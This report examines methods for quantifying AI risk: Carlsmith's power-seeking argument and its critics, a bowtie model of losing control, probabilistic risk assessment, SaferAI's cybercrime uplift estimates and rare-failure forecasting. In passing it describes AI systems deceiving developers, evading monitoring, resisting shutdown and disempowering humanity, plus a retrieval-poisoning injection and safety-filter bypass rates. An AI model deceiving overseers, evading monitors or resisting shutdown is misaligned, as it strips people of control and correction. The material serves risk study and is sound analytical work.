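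Bentham's Bulldog accepts that too many stages can mislead, but defends his method by saying that people also go wrong by failing to multiply at all. Carlsmith similarly says that short arguments and direct guesses can hide steps that still need to happen. But his whole scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of this type are generally wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

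I don't think either fallacy gives us a reason to prefer a direct guess. Both are warnings about how people fill in the numbers, and neither can be used to work out how large a correction to make. One clear advantage of a chain of premises over a direct guess is that two people can compare their chains.

### Finding the disagreement

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021), who also works at MIRI, gave his own probabilities for the three-premise version of the argument and arrived at 77%.

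| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | about 5% | 77% | about 17 |

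The table shows that timing accounts for very little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. They disagree most about what happens after people deploy dangerous systems. Soares thinks an AI's abilities will probably arrive in jumps. A system that gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine can't do 90% of the harm, but one that gets all the way might kill everyone in an afternoon. Carlsmith replies that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and took years to improve. He expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond. The two could therefore learn something from evidence about how suddenly dangerous abilities appear, and they could not have known this from the totals alone. Soares thinks even 77% is somewhat too low, partly because he may have committed the multiple-stage fallacy himself.

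Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, puts their median at 9.15%. The reviewers mostly agreed that a permanent AI takeover would be a catastrophe, but their answers on whether the necessary systems would be possible in time were spread almost evenly across the whole range. A few were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's breakdown at all, so the method gives no estimate for them.

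### Does being less certain make us safer?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, starts from the spread of opinion at each step and reaches a much lower figure. Bates wrote it for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if somebody invents artificial general intelligence. The Fund had said that an estimate as low as 3% would greatly change its priorities.

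Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's six steps but assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist, dropped the 2070 deadline, and set aside cases where someone deliberately orders an AI to do something catastrophic. When he averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the averages, he got 18.7%.

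The survey allows a rough test of the multiple-stage fallacy, because Bates also asked for the overall probability directly. The average direct answer was 23.2%, somewhat higher than the product of the steps. Among the experts, the direct answer averaged 39.1% and the product was 29.6%. If Yudkowsky's objection is right, we should expect a gap in this direction, but the averaging could also produce one. If people worried about one step tend to be worried about all of them, multiplying the group's averages gives a lower figure than multiplying each person's answers and then averaging the results.

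Bates got his headline result by having a computer pick one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. Their geometric mean of odds, one of the pooling rules from the last section, was 1.6%. The results are low because high answers to some questions can't make up for a low answer to another. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10%, and one of 100% multiply to about 1.3%.

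Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. We can test the reasoning on a chain of two steps. If both have a 50% chance, the product is 25%. Now suppose that each step's probability is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances, and that the two are independent. The product is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median has dropped from 25% to 9%, but the mean is still exactly 25%. This holds for any independent steps, because

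E[*xy*] = E[*x*] × E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where E stands for the mean and cov, the covariance, is zero when *x* and *y* are independent. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* applies the same test to Carlsmith's own numbers. As the uncertainty about each step grows, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moves.

The effect also reverses if we list the steps to safety instead of the steps to disaster. Suppose that humanity survives only if it does two difficult things, and that each has either a 10% or a 90% chance of success. The median chance of survival is now 9%, so the median risk is 91%. We are as uncertain about each step as before, but the uncertainty now raises the estimated risk instead of lowering it. An estimate that depends on which steps we list can't be strong evidence about AI.

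For most decisions, the mean is the relevant figure. In the two-step example, a ticket that pays £100 if the catastrophe happens is worth £1, £9, £9 or £81, depending on the case. If we don't know which case we are in, its fair price is the average, £25. In Bates's simulation, the independent draws should average about 18.7%, the same result as simple multiplication. Bates says that the simple mean is close to the Fund's estimate.

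He borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who had used it to explain why we see no alien civilisations. It works there because they wanted to know the probability that the number of alien civilisations is zero, which can't be read off the average. If there is a 50% chance of ten billion civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that we are alone. Carlsmith's product, by contrast, is already the probability we want.

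Some people defend the geometric mean of odds as a way to combine forecasts from different people, but few of Bates's 5,000 forecasts came from a single person. A typical one combines an optimist's answer about alignment with a pessimist's answer about containment. Mixing answers this way also removes any correlation between the steps, and Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. If the two steps in the example are always both 10% or both 90%, the mean product rises from 25% to 41%.

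The 1.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk, but Bates's advice to look at the whole distribution is sound. In about 5% of his simulations, the risk was 50% or more. A funder might well want to know whether our world is like those or like the safe ones, and his results suggest looking at whether people could stop a misbehaving AI before it disempowered humanity. The experts in his survey differed from everyone else mainly on this question, and it was also one of those whose answers best separated the safe simulations from the dangerous ones.

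### Running opinions through a simulation

A preprint posted in June 2026, which had not been through peer review, takes simulation further. It models the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070 as a bowtie, a diagram with threats on the left, the accident in the middle and consequences on the right. Barriers that might stop each threat or limit each consequence stand in between. (The next section explains the fault and event trees behind the calculation.)

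The preprint estimates the chance of losing control of AI from six threats. One is an AI that deceives its developers, which it gives a probability of 20%. That AI has to get past three safeguards, each with an estimated failure rate: training that teaches it to accept correction (60%), monitoring (50%), and techniques for aligning powerful AI (45%). Multiplying the four numbers gives 2.7%. The preprint does the same for the other threats, adds the results, and repeats the calculation 1,000 times with inputs drawn from a range around each number. The median chance of losing control is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

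Multiplying and adding the preprint's most likely values by hand gives 12.4%, so the simulation was hardly needed for the central estimate. It mainly adds a 90% interval, which is remarkably narrow for an event that has never happened, largely because the simulation draws every input independently, so high values for some usually cancel low values for others. But the inputs could easily be wrong in the same direction, since a mistaken view of how hard AI is to control would affect nearly all of them. The result is about 4% with every input at the bottom of its range and about 30% with every input at the top. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, moving only the six starting threats to the ends of their ranges gives 8.2% and 17.9%, both outside the 90% interval.

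The inputs are opinions, or readings of other people's opinions. For many of them, the preprint states that no direct quotation supports the number, which was inferred from a general discussion. It also cites Carlsmith for a 65% chance that power-seeking AI resists shutdown, but neither of the 65% figures in his six premises is about shutdown. The preprint counts its agreement with expert estimates as evidence in its favour, but some agreement was to be expected because it drew on Carlsmith and the AI Impacts surveys to choose its inputs.

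A simulation like this can still be useful for working out what a set of opinions implies, though it cannot show that the opinions are right. In this one, the result depends most on how likely the threats are to begin with, next on alignment techniques, and very little on licensing and access controls.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Varying the inputs also leaves out the possibility that the whole structure is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

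P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given". A report normally supplies only P(X | A), and a reader has to estimate the rest.

Suppose a company's safety report puts the chance of its AI system escaping human control next year at one in ten million, and we think there is a 2% chance that the report is seriously flawed. If it is, we would put the chance of escape at one in 200. The sound-argument part of the formula contributes about one in ten million, and the flawed-argument part contributes 0.02 × 0.005, or one in 10,000. The total is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed. Making the report's calculation more precise would not reduce that chance.

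A 2% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. These error rates are a reason to be wary of very small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the probability of a particle collider disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small.

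Most estimates of AI catastrophe are much larger than that, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes in reply to people who compare them to far-fetched threats. Ord and colleagues say that allowing for a flawed argument makes little difference to a moderate probability, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. That assumes the argument is very likely to be sound, though. They distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model built on it and in the calculation. Carlsmith's calculation just multiplies six numbers, so a serious error is more likely in the theory that capable agents tend to seek power or in the choice of premises. A 30% chance of such an error would not be absurd. If we would put the risk at 1% given that error, his 5.1% estimate falls to 3.9%. If we would put the risk at 20%, because the argument had overlooked worse routes to disaster, the estimate rises to 9.6%.

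The correction pulls very high estimates down for the same reason it pulls very low ones up. If a person's argument implies a 99.9% chance of doom, but they allow a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and would say 30% if it were, their overall estimate should be about 93%.

An independent argument for the same conclusion helps, because the conclusion loses its support only if both arguments are flawed. There have been few such arguments. Bates searched two online forums for analyses of AI catastrophe that gave probabilities for explicit steps, and he found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews of it that put new numbers on much the same steps.

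## How do engineering risk models turn AI capabilities into expected harm?

Carlsmith's argument follows one route to disaster and ends in a probability. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors and spacecraft use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which follows many routes and also estimates how much damage each would do. In 2025 two research groups adapted PRA to AI. One group's method produces a report card of rough risk levels for an AI system, and the other's produces an expected loss in dollars per year.

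### Trees and networks

Suppose a company uses an AI system to approve invoices, and criminals submit fake ones. In tests, the system fails to detect 4% of the fakes and obeys instructions hidden in another 2%. A human reviewer checks whatever the system approves. She misses 10% of fakes when tested on a separate batch.

A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes. The accident here is that the company pays a fake invoice. For that to happen, both the system and the reviewer must fail, so an AND gate joins the two failures and we multiply their probabilities. The system can fail in either of two ways, so an OR gate joins those and we add their probabilities. (If both could happen at once, we would subtract the overlap.) The company therefore pays (4% + 2%) × 10%, or 0.6%, of fake invoices.

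An event tree starts from the first event and works forwards, with a branch wherever something might stop the accident. Suppose the bank recovers half of the payments that go out. Then the system rejects 94% of fakes, the reviewer catches 5.4%, the bank recovers the money for 0.3%, and the remaining 0.3% end in a loss. A company that receives 1,000 fakes a year for $20,000 each should expect to lose three payments, or $60,000. The bowtie in the last section has a fault tree on the left of the accident and an event tree on the right.

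Both trees assume that the fake invoices the AI approves are no harder for the reviewer to catch than any others. A Bayesian network can drop this assumption. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a separate probability for every state of its causes. Suppose one fake in five is a copy of a real supplier's invoice, and the rest are cruder. The AI approves 22% of the copies and 2% of the cruder fakes, while the reviewer misses 42% of the copies and 2% of the cruder fakes. The overall failure rates are still 6% for the AI and 10% for the reviewer, but both now miss the same fake 1.9% of the time, three times as often as before. The expected loss rises to about $188,000.

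*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) notes that these tools are standard in other dangerous industries. They are harder to apply inside an AI system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains that engineers can measure or model the failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts whose failure rates can be measured or modeled in this way, and an advanced system may fail in ways that nobody included in the risk model.

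### A report card in powers of ten

Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, PRA for AI, starts from the characteristics of the whole system. Assessors work through a list with four headings: capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as biochemistry; affordances, meaning what the system can reach and use, such as the internet; and impact domains, the parts of the world it could damage. For each entry, they imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, keep everything else the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For instance, if our invoice system could send payments itself, nobody would be there to catch its mistakes, even though its capabilities would be unchanged.

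Assessors have to look for harm an AI system causes by succeeding at a task, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, as well as harm it causes by failing, such as misreading a medical scan. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the successes to cause the larger harms. They also think these harms are harder to test for, because measures such as accuracy mostly track mistakes. A system can combine the two, for example if it plans well but doesn't notice side effects, and so carries out an unsafe plan effectively.

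The assessors then connect each hazard to a harm. In one of the framework's examples, an attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions in the store that an AI system searches to answer questions. The system retrieves the document while handling a routine question, follows the instructions, and sends private data to an outsider. Assessors can trace a path like this forwards from the system or backwards from the harm, and doing both helps them notice paths they would otherwise miss. They can also consult a list of ways harm spreads beyond its first victims. For example, if many hospitals use similar diagnostic systems, a bias against one group of patients may appear in all of them at once.

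To estimate how likely a path is, assessors break it into steps. A simple version is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

Assessors can use test results as partial evidence when estimating a step in a risk model. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, an assessor would consider how closely the test resembled real use when estimating how often real attackers would succeed.

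The answer goes into one of nine likelihood bands. The top band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom one anything less likely than one in a trillion. Six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, take account of deaths, economic damage and environmental harm. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Wisakanto and colleagues use such wide bands because an exact probability for something unprecedented would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Bands also let assessors set aside small disagreements. Two assessors who estimate a scenario's probability at one in 200 and one in 700 can agree that it lies between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and spend their time on a scenario where they differ by a factor of a thousand. The disadvantage is that a safeguard could halve a risk and leave it in the same band.

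The report card shows the highest risk level that the assessors found for each group of characteristics, and the highest overall. If members of a team disagree, they compare their assumptions and use the highest estimate that they still find defensible after the discussion. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that an average could not hide the worst scenario. But a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same overall risk level as a system with forty. A second table, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, helps to distinguish the two. A team that examines more scenarios will also tend to find a higher maximum, even if the system is no more dangerous. The report card is therefore more useful for finding the parts of a system that need attention than for estimating its total expected harm.

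The framework also depends on its users' fallible judgment. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors struggle to distinguish very small probabilities, that the tool's examples may limit what they consider, and that another team might reach a different result. When they published the framework, the tool was a spreadsheet at an early stage of user testing.

### From attackers to dollars

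*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates expected harm directly, applying SaferAI's six-step method from the methodology paper to cybercrime. For each type of attack, it multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million, the expected result is 50 successes and $100 million in losses a year.

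None of these four quantities is known exactly. Suppose we are 90% sure that each true value lies between a third of our estimate and three times it, and that the errors follow a lognormal distribution, so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 3 to the power of √4, or 9, because the exponent grows with the square root of the number of quantities multiplied. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3⁴, or 81.

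| How the errors behave | Middle half of the distribution | 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $41m to $246m | $11m to $900m | $244m |
| All move together | $16m to $606m | $1.2m to $8.1bn | $3.5bn |

The median is $100 million in both rows, but the mean, which is the expected loss, is 14 times higher in the second. If the errors move together, more than nine-tenths of the distribution lies below the mean, because a small chance of enormous losses raises the mean. The errors could easily move together. If AI turns out to be more useful to criminals than the experts believed, there will probably be more attackers, attempts, successes and damage than they estimated.

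The table also shows that how uncertain an estimate looks depends on which interval a chart displays. SaferAI's charts of uplift, the increase in expected harm due to AI, mark the middle half of each distribution. For the first row of our example, such a chart would show a sixfold range, although the 90% interval covers an 81-fold range.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The first of SaferAI's six steps is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept nine combinations, ranging from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a leading state's hackers stealing missile designs. They favoured attacks that had been common and excluded those where they did not expect AI to help much.

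The second step is to break each scenario into its four quantities, and the chance of success into stages. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving between its machines, and copying data out. An attack succeeds only if every tactic it needs succeeds, so the model multiplies the tactics' probabilities of success, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. A more detailed model of attacks on one network would have needed more estimates than experts could supply, and would have been of little use for other networks.

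The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is the expected loss if AI gave attackers negligible help. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms shows how much judgement this takes. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups that use ransomware rented from larger gangs. They assumed that roughly 200 of these are teams of about ten people, 40% of those attack firms of the right size, 40% of those both lock the victim's files and steal its data, and 29% of those break in through a flaw in a public website or device. This leaves about ten groups. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates as low as one group and as high as 40.

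They estimate that each group makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500. Before accounting for any effect of AI, the total ranges from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. These extremes assume that the number of groups and the attempts per group are both at the bottom of their ranges or both at the top.

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what AI can do. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real flaws in published software. The fifth step is to ask experts how each quantity in the model would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a certain task and all the easier ones.

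AI systems don't solve tasks neatly in order of difficulty. The strongest system on BountyBench that Murray and colleagues knew of had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty on their list of 47. They added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks they could include, starting from the easiest, before the sum of the ranks exceeded 113. The answer was fourteen, whose ranks add up to 105. The model therefore treats the system as able to solve the fourteen easiest tasks, although the system had solved only two of them, and as unable to solve the three harder ones it had solved.

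### Human experts and simulated ones

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked only on ransomware against small firms, because even one scenario required about 50 sets of estimates from each person. For every question they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again.

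In the discussion, some experts thought that AI would bring few newcomers into ransomware, because technical skill is not the main barrier. For example, LockBit, a gang that rents out its software, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to reuse old public code without joining a gang. AI could also speed up the slowest technical work, but a group might not want to attack much more often if that would attract the police. Several experts doubted that results on a benchmark of hacking tasks could be used to predict how well an AI system would negotiate a ransom.

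The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%. Some answers also seemed unreliable. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five specialists with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

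Human and simulated experts both worked on the small-firm scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the model multiplies the quantities together. If three quantities are each 60% lower, the total is about one-sixteenth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

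Nobody knows the true values, so we can't conclude that the simulated experts were wrong, but some of their answers were inconsistent. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told that it could solve all the easier tasks too. Their estimates were also closer together than the human experts' estimates, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one language model simulated all five experts. The human experts' estimates spread out more as the questions moved to AI systems that did not yet exist, while the simulated experts' estimates did not.

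In the sixth step, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Because SaferAI's simulation uses one expert per draw, it preserves correlations between that expert's answers, such as when someone is pessimistic about every quantity. Bates's simulation in the last section lost these correlations by mixing different people's answers. SaferAI's approach still can't allow for mistakes that all the experts share.

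For the human experts, the simulation gave a very lopsided distribution. More than three-quarters of the simulated losses were below the expected loss (the mean), so this headline figure depended heavily on a few very bad cases.

### What the models showed

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a future system able to solve even the hardest tasks they had chosen from the benchmarks. With the 2025 systems, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios.

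| Scenario | Attacker | Expected loss with 2025 AI | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Amateur | Higher (largest rise) | Higher |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people | Higher | Not higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Higher | Higher |
| Flooding a website with traffic | About ten professionals | Higher | Higher |
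| Ransomware, small firm | About ten professionals | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, large firm | About ten professionals | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Leading state-level team | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large electricity company | Leading state-level team | Higher | Higher |
| Spying on an arms manufacturer | Top unit of a major state | Lower | Not higher |

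Murray and colleagues had already left out attacks where they expected AI to make little difference, so an increase in most of their scenarios was to be expected. The increase in seven out of nine scenarios therefore can't be read as a finding about cybercrime in general.

The two decreases may not be real either. The simulated experts did give a reason for them, which was that current AI tools could mislead skilled hackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities, their model calculates the mean as

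(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, but could be as low as 1 or as high as 70. The mean is 18.5. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 12, with a range from 8 to 18. The mean falls by a third, to 12.3, even though the most likely number rose, because the narrower range cuts off the long upper tail. Simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow, so the same effect could have hidden part of the increase in the other scenarios.

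The largest rise was for phishing, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to research victims and write personal emails. Neither benchmark tests those skills, so the estimate in this scenario depends more on the simulated experts' general knowledge than on any measured score, although phishing may well be where AI helps criminals most.

Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each of the four quantities contributed to the change in risk. They compared logarithms because the quantities are multiplied together. If AI quadruples the number of attackers and doubles the chance of success, the risk rises eightfold, and by this measure the number of attackers accounts for two-thirds of the increase. No quantity contributed the most in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker did not contribute the most in any of them. Expected losses were much higher still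 at the more advanced level of AI.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but they think the results can still help people compare risks and decide which to deal with first. This is reasonable if the errors are about the same size in every scenario. That is doubtful because the narrow-range problem lowers the estimate most where the baseline was most uncertain, so even the ranking of the scenarios could be wrong.

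### Could real losses test the model?

Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper that if a model implies AI will multiply losses by ten and the yearly figures don't change, people can look for the mistake.

For cybercrime, though, losses can change sharply for reasons unrelated to AI. Average ransom payments to LockBit's partners were about $30,000 in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the gang. A model that correctly predicted that AI would double payments would have looked badly wrong for that gang. An analyst would need to estimate what losses would have been without AI, and that estimate would also be uncertain.

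The cyber results are also hard to compare with actual losses in 2026, because Murray and colleagues say the results are not a forecast. They assume that every attacker in a scenario has full use of the best AI with its safeguards removed, and that defenders do nothing new in response. Real losses should be lower than the model's estimates if many criminals use weaker tools or if companies improve their defences. The estimates of how much AI helps attackers might still be right even if losses turned out lower.

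The model's distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, but not how much losses vary from year to year. That variation is large when attacks are rare. If a power company faces a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack, its expected loss is $10 million a year, but in most decades it will lose nothing. Ten years without an attack would be weak evidence about whether the 1% estimate was right.

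The parts of the model would be easier to check than the total. Researchers could ask two groups to attack the same test network, one with AI and one without, and compare how often they succeed. They could also use security companies' records to check whether the number of active gangs or attempts has risen. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI. Rodriguez's team looked for the most expensive steps in an attack and measured how much AI reduced their cost. Such data could replace some of the guesses, but they would be incomplete because criminals rarely publish their failures, victims often keep quiet, and nobody can run a realistic trial with a major state's best hackers.

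Nine scenarios would not add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime, even if every part were accurate. Murray and colleagues often narrowed a scenario to make it easier to estimate, which left more types of cybercrime uncovered. They also say that their approach can't account for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. A low total could therefore reflect missing scenarios rather than a small risk.

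### Biological weapons and loss of control

SaferAI also intends its method to cover biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The methodology paper mentions estimates by Righetti (2025) and by Halstead and Righetti (2025) that take a similar approach to biology. These researchers start from a hypothetical result, such as AI raising by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. Any such estimate has to account for every step between making a virus and causing an epidemic, and the laboratory result provides little evidence about most of them.

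History helps somewhat in estimating the baseline risk of biological attacks, because the lack of recent attacks limits how high that risk could plausibly be. If a certain type of attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 years. However, 30 years without an attack fits a yearly chance of 1% almost as well as one of 0.01%. If AI multiplied the risk by ten, a 1% yearly chance would become roughly 10%, and a 0.01% chance would become 0.1%.

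Loss of control has no meaningful baseline without AI, because there would be nothing to lose control of. Murray and colleagues encounter a milder form of this problem in cybercrime. Amateur hackers do not currently attack the control systems of uranium plants, so the baseline number of attacks is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. In such cases modelers have to estimate the new rate directly, as they did for the six starting threats in the bowtie model of loss of control.

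## Can tests of an AI system show how often it will cause harm?

Developers can run an AI system many times and count how often it does something dangerous, instead of asking experts to estimate the rate. This works well when failures are common. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 50 of 1,000 trials, its failure rate under those conditions is about 5%, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 6.5%. But the failures that worry people most are far rarer, and they can still occur many times in a system with many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test uses hundreds or thousands of prompts, while released language models handle billions of requests a day.

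### What zero failures prove

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so if the rate were above 3 in 10,000, more than 95% of such tests would have at least one failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. For any large number of trials *n* with no failures, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

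| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The upper bound is not a best guess of the true rate, because a clean result is also consistent with a rate of zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A clean result can also occur when the true rate is at or above the bound. A developer who runs 10,000 tests for each of 100 harms, each with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, can expect clean results for about five of them.

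### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues get more information from a test by estimating how often each prompt produces unwanted behaviour. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses once might still produce that behaviour on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the share of replies that show the behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts where this probability is highest, and their method forecasts the highest probability to expect among many more prompts than were tested.

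In a simplified example, the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a quarter, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of about 2%. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test instead of two. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

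Jones and colleagues tried the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to predict what would happen with many more. The researchers compared these forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the test prompts.

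| What they forecast | Typical error from the worst prompts | Typical error from the standard curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability (1,000 test prompts) | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (1,000 test prompts) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The method was better than the standard curve, but a 50-fold error is still large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the standard curve. This difference matters because underestimates give developers false confidence.

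Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular text, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword, though a reply with the right keyword may still be useless to a criminal. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

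Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests would be a millionfold step. They expect the straight line to continue that far, but checking this would require the very large test that the method is meant to avoid.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Some failures may depend on inputs so unusual that no test prompt comes close to causing them. Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, compared two ways to estimate the probability of such failures.

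In importance sampling, testers search for dangerous inputs and then correct for the extra failures this finds. If they draw an input 1,000 times more often than it would normally appear, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers inside the model just before it chooses an output. Wu and Hilton's main version splits these numbers into two parts for each input, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 65,536 inputs, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial cases, some of which may produce the failure even if no real input did. This method assumes that the two parts are independent.

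Wu and Hilton used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, so that they could measure the true probabilities. A "failure" meant that a model chose a particular word or piece of a word next. They ran the models on 4.3 billion random inputs to find outputs with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate those probabilities. Importance sampling did best. The method that recombines internal numbers came next, and a simpler form of extrapolation was barely better than giving the same guess every time.

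Their scoring rule punishes underestimates more than overestimates. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the penalty is

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

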